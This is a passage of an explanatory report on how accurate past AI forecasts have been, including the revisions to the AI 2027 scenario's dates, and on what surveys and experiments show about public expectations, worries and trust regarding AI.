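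The tournament also produced long-range forecasts, reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. To qualify, a system had to withstand two hours of questioning by people trying to tell it from a human, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn an old Atari game in 100 hours of play or less, but it did not have to replace any human workers.

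LEAP's standard for AGI is much harder to meet than the 2022 tournament's, yet its superforecasters gave a median date of 2047, if AGI comes this century. That is thirteen years earlier than superforecasters in 2022 expected the weaker system. The two panels did not have exactly the same members, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large change. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey, its superforecasters put the chance of AI that could fully and cheaply substitute for human labor by 2070 at 13%.

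Later forecasts, made by people who had seen ChatGPT and its successors, have also proved too cautious. For example, LEAP's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems in 2000, and Murphy and colleagues noted that mathematicians had solved only one. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis.

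If an expert gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2040 and it happens, that doesn't exactly refute the forecast, but the timing can still be surprising. Spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, a 60% chance is four percentage points a year, or about 5% by November 2026. Most panelists probably expected AI to get better at mathematics over time, in which case they would have given the early years an even lower chance.

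LEAP's forecasts of time horizons began to look too low even sooner. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and within 20 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

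The experts' forecast had the horizon growing from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December. That implies doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had measured for 2019 to 2025. With the doubling time of four months that Kokotajlo had adopted by then, the horizon would have passed six hours by the end of December. The experts may not have done this calculation, but their forecast fits the old trend rather than the faster recent one.

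Even a forecast based on results up to April 2026 was overtaken within the year. A research team had measured how long a task models can do without first writing out their reasoning, and it predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra could do nearly everything in the test set, but its low end is still above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

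### AI 2027 and its moving dates

Most forecasters expected too little progress, but one prominent group at first expected slightly too much. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had become known for a 2021 blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the post as almost uncannily right, and some of its errors were in predicting events too late. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. But he also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

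*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and by the end of the year is superintelligent, meaning far beyond human ability. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but that it would more likely than not come later. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a prediction of the year.

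A forecaster's most likely year for AGI (her mode) can be earlier than the year by which she gives it at least an even chance of arriving (her median). Suppose she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never." Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030, because the running total is 47% by the end of 2029 and doesn't pass 50% until 2030. If a reporter quotes her mode one year and her median the next, readers will see a three-year delay even though her forecast hasn't changed.

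When Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors began drafting *AI 2027*, his median forecast for AGI was 2027. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. By the time they published the scenario in 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and his coauthor Eli Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 in the title because rewriting a nearly finished story for a one-year change would have been a lot of trouble. Over the rest of 2025, progress seemed slower than in the story, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035.

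Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also lowers the author's estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the start of 2029, from 25% to about 15%.

Kokotajlo's own median moved later by about two and a half years, and the press covered the delay. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity," and the Irish Examiner ran the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer." The AI Futures Project objected that several outlets had implied the group was once confident of 2027, and had compared the old most likely year with a new median or with a different kind of output from the group's model. Some had also credited Kokotajlo with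 dates that came from Lifland's settings, the default on the group's website.

The forecasters accepted part of the blame, since they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely years very prominently. In a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of them said that they had written to each publication's contact address, and that the only publication to reply denied any error.

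In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. Some of the misses were large. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best result was 74.5%. They had slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting a rate of $18 billion a year when it reached about $20 billion.

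The grade depends on choices that an outsider might make differently. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises it from 65% to 75%. Time horizons grew 4% faster than the group's model had implied, but only two-thirds as fast as in a graph the group had published, which contained an error. Still, the 65% pace can be used to roughly correct the story's timeline. In the story, the final acceleration starts about 21 months after publication. At 65% speed, it would start after about 32 months, at the end of 2027.

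Then the forecasts turned around.

| Forecast made | What has to exist | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental work | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | The same | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
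| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The dates are medians except in the last row. The automated coder is the easiest of the three milestones. In April Kokotajlo and colleagues cited faster growth in time horizons and the growing usefulness of coding agents as reasons for moving their forecasts earlier. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) correctly reported the milestone and dates of that shift.

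The August figures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the milestone would be reached between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's range for the same milestone ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The two had worked on the same model for months and shared nearly all their evidence.

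Some reports were still wrong or out of date months after a forecast changed. In October 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. He had actually moved it from 2028 to the end of 2030, and by October he had been revising his dates earlier for half a year.

The November change rested mainly on METR's latest estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune," says that METR spent 11 weeks investigating and used a combined score from many tests. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's own help accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

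The extra speed was 0.9 of the old pace, and AI accounted for 80% of it, or about 0.7, so on these figures AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. In February they had marked themselves down for expecting too much progress, but by autumn they had been badly surprised by how fast it was. They now estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

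The new dates are only as reliable as that estimate. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean that little had changed. The 80% share is explicitly a guess. The Chinese report included both cautions and the condition that nobody deliberately slows development. In the United States, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) had the headline "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year," in which "as soon as" marks the early end of a range.

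### How far the results can be trusted

Forecasts about measurable tasks have mostly been too cautious since 2022, but a simple count of hits and misses exaggerates this. A question with a distant deadline can only close early if the event happens. The experts who doubted that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 could be proved wrong in 2026 but not proved right until 2041. Many overly optimistic forecasts for 2030 or 2040 therefore haven't been counted as errors yet. The Olympiad question is better evidence because it was going to close within about three years whether or not AI succeeded.

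The misses are also not independent of each other. Forecasters who did not foresee how quickly language models would learn to reason would have been wrong about the Olympiad, other mathematics problems and long programming tasks for the same reason, so ten such misses may provide little more evidence than two or three. Even on tests, forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress. In a separate survey, they expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best models reached 81%.

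The recent errors still matter. Both experts and superforecasters made them, several appeared within months, and some forecasters made them even after adjusting for having expected progress to be too slow. Someone who hears that a panel expects AI to pass a particular test in 2030 has good reason to suspect it will happen sooner.

That reasoning is much weaker for human-level AI. The forecasts of it whose deadlines have passed, from Simon's to Musk's, were too early. Tests also measure work whose answers a computer can check, which is where AI improves fastest. Simon and Minsky wrongly assumed that success at hard, well-defined problems would carry over to everything else. Today's forecasters have years of measurements that Simon and Minsky lacked, but they still have to make a similar assumption.

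Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 2022 tournament questions that have closed. A clear difference would have been a reason to trust one group's date for advanced AI more, but this result gives no reason to prefer either 2060 or 2046.

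## What opinion surveys show the public believes

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether people were making AI out to be a bigger or smaller deal than it really is. Only 21% said bigger, while 36% said smaller and 36% said people were describing it about right. The survey, published in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, used a panel that Pew recruits by picking home addresses at random, which makes it more reliable than a poll of people who signed up online.

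Most Americans did not think that AI was overhyped, even before the rapid progress of the following year. This is some evidence against the claim that they dismiss it, but the question was about AI in general. Someone could be thinking of faked videos or cheating students when they say people underrate AI, and have no view about machines matching human intelligence.

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Rob Wiblin of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI. The share who had heard "a lot" rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on the field. It was 62% among adults under 30 and 32% among those 65 and older. But a person could hear a lot about AI through talk of chatbots and homework without hearing any forecasts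 of human-level AI.

Wiblin said he wanted the interview partly because he and almost everyone he talks to about AI are out of touch with how the public feels. Amodei may be out of touch too.

### What people worry about

In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In 2023, 48% of Americans were already concerned that AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes toward AI and other nonhuman minds. The 73% that Quinnipiac found in 2026 is 25 points higher, but the two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the difference doesn't measure how much opinion changed.

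Fear of losing control looks much less common in other surveys. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which the polling company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64%, becoming dependent on AI for thinking 56%, and misinformation 52%. No other harm worried a majority. AI "going rogue" ranked below criminal use, surveillance and terrorism.

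Neither "fewer than half" nor 73% is the true level of worry. Events between late 2025 and 2026 may explain some of the gap, and the question format probably explains some too. People asked directly about human survival have to think about it, while people working down a list of 20 harms can skip it and tick the ones that seem closer.

Pew asked people how risky AI was for society, then asked the 57% who rated the risk as high or very high to explain why in their own words. Yam and Wiblin went through the answers and found that 27% of this group wrote about the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 18% about inaccurate information, and 17% about losing control of AI. Since 17% of 57% is about 10%, roughly one American adult in ten brought up loss of control without a prompt. A notable share of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some people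 seem to have got the idea from films decades before any AI company warned of it.

The share of people who report concern about job loss depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Pew had people who saw high risk describe it in their own words, 9% of them mentioned job loss, or about 5% of all adults. When Anthropic included job loss in a list, 64% said they were worried about it. Pew also asked about risks to society, while Anthropic asked about personal concerns and counted anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale as worried, which includes mild worry. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain. Few people mention job loss unprompted, though most agree that AI may take jobs when someone raises it.

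### The public and Anthropic's own staff

The most direct comparison of public and insider views of AI comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked American adults and the company's employees mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all its departments. Park (2026) describes these methods in a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* ("A study of differences in expectations of AI's progress by 2030").

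Both groups considered eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and estimated when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The question was only about ability, regardless of whether anyone would use AI for the task. The groups held similar views of what AI could already do, but their forecasts for 2030 differed. Among the public, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 91% of the staff.

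This fits Amodei's explanation that doubters judge present AI correctly but do not extrapolate. It fits less well with the idea that the public is dismissive. About two in five Americans with an opinion expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery within four years, which is close to what company leaders have been forecasting.

The 39% is a share of only those members of the public who had an opinion. Between 12% and 21% answered "don't know," depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Including them lowers the 39% to between 31% and 34% of everyone who answered. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the figure rose from 39% to 44%. With samples of this size, chance alone probably doesn't explain the five-point rise, but it could also reflect a change in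 who responded to the online panel.

The groups disagreed more about their own work. Sacher and colleagues report that over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030. The average estimate was 75% of working time among the staff and 28% among the public.

This comparison is less fair to the public because many Anthropic employees write code or text at a computer, which is the work AI does best. A roofer who answers 10% may have an accurate view of both AI and roofing. On the Nobel question, everyone was forecasting the same event, so the 39% and 91% are a better measure of disagreement about AI.

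The staff and the public also differ in their experience with AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of the public. The two groups agree about what AI can do in principle, but the staff benefit far more from it, so it is not surprising that they expect more.

The researchers then used an economic model to calculate the U.S. growth rate in 2030 that each person's answers implied. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, and beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference. An economy growing at 17.1% a year doubles in under four and a half years, while one growing at 5.4% takes about thirteen. Even the public's figure is roughly twice the growth Americans are used to. But the researchers didn't ask respondents for a growth rate, and many would probably have been surprised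 by the one their answers implied.

The difference between the Anthropic staff's answers and the public's does not show that the public is wrong. People who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and employees' pay depends on the company's success. But they also see models before the public does, which might make them better forecasters. Their answers are neither a company forecast nor typical of experts. LEAP's experts, who give much later dates for AGI, might well have given answers between those of the staff and the public.

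### Surveys that asked for dates

LEAP is more useful for comparing the public with experts in general, because both groups answer the same questions with the same definitions. Stanford HAI compared their forecasts and found that the two groups agreed only 9% of the time on questions about AI's capabilities. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases.

In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. When forecasting the length of task AI could complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, the public gave a median of 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. As in Anthropic's survey, the groups nearly agreed about the near future but disagreed more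 about later years.

The public's answers, 3 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2037, imply that the time horizon will double about every seven years. The experts' answers imply a doubling about every three years. METR had measured one every seven months, and at that rate AI would go from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 8 hours by the autumn of 2027. These rates deserve little weight because they come from the medians of separate questions, but they suggest that both groups expected a sharp slowdown and that the public expected something close to a halt.

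The public's view of AI's importance has also hardly changed. On Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8, LEAP's experts raised their average forecast for 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 over the nine months to spring 2026, and its superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Wait-and-see caution can't easily explain this, because the public started lower and had the same nine months of news. This is probably the best evidence for Amodei's view.

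The public expects slower AI progress than experts do on some questions, but it gave AI a better chance than they did of solving a major mathematical problem by 2030. That may reflect insight, or just the tendency of people who know little about a question to answer near the middle of the scale.

One much larger reported disagreement is a mistake. The AI Index's chapter highlights state that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. But the chapter's text gives 18% for the experts, and its chart data show a gap of about 8 points. Murphy and colleagues, who ran the survey, also give 18%. The experts therefore expected less than twice as much AI-assisted work as the public, rather than the eight times as much that the highlights imply.

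LEAP's spring survey has no published estimate from the public of when AGI will arrive. In two other surveys, ordinary people estimated when human-level AI would arrive, and the two sets of answers seem to be opposite.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey from the summer and autumn of 2024, in which 1,026 of 4,046 randomly sampled adults took part. Respondents answered whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans, and 28.4% said it would. Those who said yes then chose when they expected this to happen. Their median answer was 11 to 15 years, which means the second half of the 2030s. The abstract gives their expectation as "beyond 20 years," but only 5% of respondents chose that option.

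The second survey, the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, asked Americans when artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and superintelligence would be created. The median answers were 2 years for AGI and 5 years for each of the other two. Forecasters on Metaculus at the time expected AGI in 2032, so the American public seemed to expect it much sooner than these hobbyist forecasters did.

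| Survey | What people were asked about | Public | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI succeeding 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks | Median 2037 | Experts: 2030 |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Machines doing all types of jobs as well as humans | 72% said it would not happen | AI researchers: even odds by 2116 for all occupations |
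| Sentience Institute, 2023 | "AGI," with no definition | Median 2 years | Metaculus: 2032 |

The surveys' wording is a likelier explanation for the different results than the difference between Sweden and the United States. The Sentience Institute deliberately left its terms undefined to record what people understood by them. Todd estimates that about 10% of the public know what "AGI" stands for, which suggests that most respondents were guessing. Many researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, but respondents put them three years apart and expected human-level AI and superintelligence at the same time. Someone who had just tried ChatGPT and found that it could talk about anything might reasonably have considered it general intelligence and answered that AGI already existed or would very soon.

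The Swedish question set a far higher bar, because "all types of jobs" includes plumbers, nurses and priests. Respondents to Grace's survey also gave later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks, and Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their own wording may have made people more skeptical. Another of their results supports this: more Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job. This makes sense if people answering the jobs question were picturing robots doing physical work, such as plumbing, rather than judging how intelligent AI will become.

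The form of the answer also matters. The Swedish respondents first had to say whether the event would happen at all, so anyone who gave it a 40% chance would have had to answer no, which the researchers listed under "Never." A question that asks only when something will be created may lead people to assume that it will be.

One person could give both answers without contradicting herself. If she thinks chatbots are already generally intelligent but robots will never replace plumbers, she would tell the Sentience Institute that AGI is at most a year or two away and tell the Swedish researchers that AI will never do all jobs.

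It isn't clear that the Swedes expected full automation later than experts did. Across the earlier periods combined, 13% of them expected machines to do every job within ten years, by 2034. In Grace's survey, researchers on average gave the automation of all occupations a 10% chance by 2037. Because the first figure is a share of people and the second is an average probability, the comparison doesn't show that the Swedes expected it sooner. But they don't look especially doubtful compared with experts' answers to the most similar question.

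### Jobs in general and one's own job

People might believe the forecasts and still think the consequences will fall on others. Americans are more pessimistic than AI experts about jobs in general. In a 2024 Pew survey that Stanford HAI reproduces, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years and 5% expected more. Among AI experts, 39% expected fewer and 19% expected more.

*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the first results of a monthly index from Axios and the polling company CivicScience, which surveyed more than 7,300 adults online in October 2026. Overall sentiment toward AI was 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly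 different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported similarly mixed views in Anthropic's survey of nearly 11,000 people, who expected real productivity gains and some pain for workers in jobs exposed to AI.

People are calmer about their own jobs. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in the spring of 2025, and 56% said AI was not likely to replace their current job within five years. Only 11% said it was very likely. These figures can't be compared directly with Pew's, which covered one country and a twenty-year period. But Ipsos also asked people whether AI would improve the job market and their own jobs over the next five years, and North Americans and Europeans were more hopeful about their own jobs.

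This gap between what people expect for jobs in general and for their own is what one would see if they thought AI would take other people's jobs, but it doesn't prove that they are deceiving themselves. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone would be right to expect fewer jobs, and nine workers in ten would be right to expect to keep theirs.

In Anthropic's August survey, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found this link to be about equally strong among the public and Anthropic's staff. The staff seem to have much the same view as the public of how AI will affect employment, but they expect AI to be able to do more.

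In the Public Record survey, job loss worried 54% of people who used AI daily at work and 70% of those who never used it, so seeing what AI can do does not seem to make people more alarmed. Anthropic suggests that regular users may have learned to work alongside AI or found out where it fails. They may also have started using AI because they were already more optimistic about it. Worry was almost 10 points more common, however, among people with postgraduate degrees than among people who had not gone beyond high school.

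### Whom people trust with AI

In the same survey, 15% of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any group. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. Anthropic, itself an AI company, paid for the survey and published the result, so there is little reason to suspect it of biasing the companies' figure downward.

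A person might believe Amodei's forecast but strongly object to him deciding how to respond to it. The 15% figure for trust in companies' decisions is therefore at most indirect evidence of how people receive his forecasts. Among experts the figure is 43%, which is nearly three times as high but still a minority.

Trust figures are also sensitive to wording. In spring 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country it surveyed, while Pew found that 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anthropic's figure was 20%, so three surveys in one year produced quite different results for what most people would regard as the same question. The order of institutions in Anthropic's list deserves more confidence than the exact percentages, because each respondent judged every institution in the same terms.

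### How much a worried answer means

People can sincerely tell a pollster that they are worried about AI without having any firm belief about the future, considering AI more important than rent or health care, or changing their plans.

Anthropic's survey question about dependency shows that worry about AI can be only loosely related to a person's own life. Among people who worried about becoming dependent on AI, only about a fifth expected significant disruption if it became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. Many of the worried were presumably thinking about the future or about someone else, perhaps their children.

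Support for slowing AI down also depends on how the question is posed. In 2023, 71% of Americans told the Sentience Institute that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, but when the question was whether they opposed it, 37% said they did. These figures add up to 108%, so at least some of the support came from people's tendency to agree with any statement they are given. Support is also lower when people have to choose among measures. When respondents to the Public Record survey chose the three that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 27% included slowing development for safety and 47% included making companies legally liable for harm.

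People may hold their expected dates just as weakly. In 2023, the median American respondent expected AI to reach human level by 2028. Anyone who firmly believed that had good reason to rethink a mortgage or a child's choice of degree, but the median respondent probably did nothing of the kind.

Many people have not made up their minds. When Pew asked adults whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 43% said harm, 24% said benefit, and a third were not sure. Yam compared that third to undecided voters, whose answers may change with the news. In her view, most people don't think about AI much, and someone asked for an opinion on the spot may not have one.

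## Experiments that gave people AI forecasts and warnings

Polls can't show whether people who expect slow AI progress have rejected the experts' forecasts or never heard them. Researchers can learn more from a survey experiment, in which they show a text to some respondents, chosen at random, and compare their answers with the others'. Random selection makes it almost certain that a large enough difference comes from the text.

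The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the experiment most relevant to Amodei's complaint. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to bring "transformative AI," which could replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The first of these groups read that this would happen in 2026, the second in 2030 and the third in 2060. The control group received no timeline.

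Respondents then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

The group that read a 2026 forecast was not the most alarmed in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). According to the abstract, shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies in the study. When Menon and Zhang pooled everyone who had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy preferences. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself.

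UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is inconsistent about which timelines raised worry. It first attributes slightly more anxiety to the shorter timelines, but later attributes a significant rise in worry to the 2060 text alone. The first claim doesn't match the paper's abstract.

Menon and Zhang's result also doesn't show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones, because it is compatible with the date making no difference at all. Each group had only about 610 people, so if all three texts raised worry by the same small amount, luck could easily make one comparison with the control group statistically significant and leave the other two just short. Pooling the 1,830 readers would make the effect easier to detect, which fits the pattern Menon and Zhang found.

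The date could still make a small difference, because with groups of this size, researchers would miss a true five-point gap on a yes-or-no question more than half the time.

### Why the date might not matter

According to the release, readers may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so this explanation is a guess, but a plausible one. Anyone who had used ChatGPT in early 2024 could reasonably doubt that its successors would be replacing nurses two years later, and most AI researchers would probably have shared that doubt, given the late dates they gave for full automation in Grace's survey.

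It is also odd that the 2060 text would worry respondents. Someone who was 31 in 2024 will be 67 in 2060, so most American adults had little reason to fear for their own jobs on that date. If the text did worry them, they may have been thinking about their children or the economy as a whole. Or the text may just have reminded them that AI could take jobs, in which case any date would have had the same effect.

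One possible but weak explanation is that the near dates didn't surprise people. The median respondent in Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* already expected human-level AI by 2028. Someone who expects that would find a forecast of 2026 only slightly alarming, and a forecast of 2060 should be a relief. The explanation is weak because many of those respondents were probably guessing.

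Menon and Zhang emphasize that beliefs about automation are "stubborn." Reading a forecast did not meaningfully change their respondents' views on when jobs would disappear. Zhang had reported in a 2022 paper that the threat of automation did not change policy preferences either.

A British experiment also suggests that people's sense of their own risk is hard to shift. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of 1,041 working-age adults direct exposure to generative AI. These people did not feel more at risk afterwards and viewed the technology more favorably, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. Menon and Zhang's readers, by contrast, had become more concerned without changing their policy views. A campaign that worries people may therefore not win support for any policy, and people may come to support a policy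 without being more worried.

The remaining explanation is that one short text changes little, especially when people have been reading about AI for over a year. Other experiments used texts of different lengths, which gives some idea of how much length matters.

### Headlines, political statements and longer reading

Even headlines can change people's answers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none.

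The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point while the rest stay put. When people in the third experiment answered on a ten-point scale instead, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. Without that correction, a few of the 69 would pass by luck.

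Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test a common criticism of extinction warnings, that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing social biases. If the criticism were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have rated present harms as less serious. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. But the drop did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, and other measures showed no clear change or a slight rise in concern. People considered present harms more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had seen.

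This is fairly good evidence that an individual reader can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures. A survey respondent can give every danger a high rating, but editors have limited space on the front page and parliamentary committees have limited time. Extinction could take space and time from other subjects even if no reader became less concerned about them.

A longer text with an explicit political message also changed policy views. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity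 and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In a balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement tended to change opinions more among people whose earlier beliefs conflicted with it, so opinions moved closer together.

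One possible reason these statements affected policy views when Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not is sample size. About 2,700 people read each statement, while Menon and Zhang's groups had 610 people each. In groups that small, an effect of 6.7 points would have been statistically significant only about two-thirds of the time. Another possible reason is that the politician argued for a response, whereas readers given a date had to work out for themselves what the government should do.

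The two studies also used different questions. Battiston and colleagues found the clear pattern when they asked whether politicians should intervene at all. When they asked about particular policies, all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, although the pessimistic statement produced more support for a robot tax than the optimistic one did. Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

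In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, from the first half of 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave people much more warning material to read. Most of their experiment was about wording, but one group read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. The researchers analyzed the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test. After reading the packet, these people viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, which may suggest that beliefs about jobs are hard to change, though the packet was mostly about other dangers.

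Hou and colleagues express the strength of their evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the question about society it was 147,324, meaning the answers were that many times more likely if reading the packet had an effect than if it had none. This is overwhelming evidence of a change, but not necessarily of a large one. The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks, because people answered different questions before and after reading, always in the same order, so some of the drop in confidence may have come from the questions.

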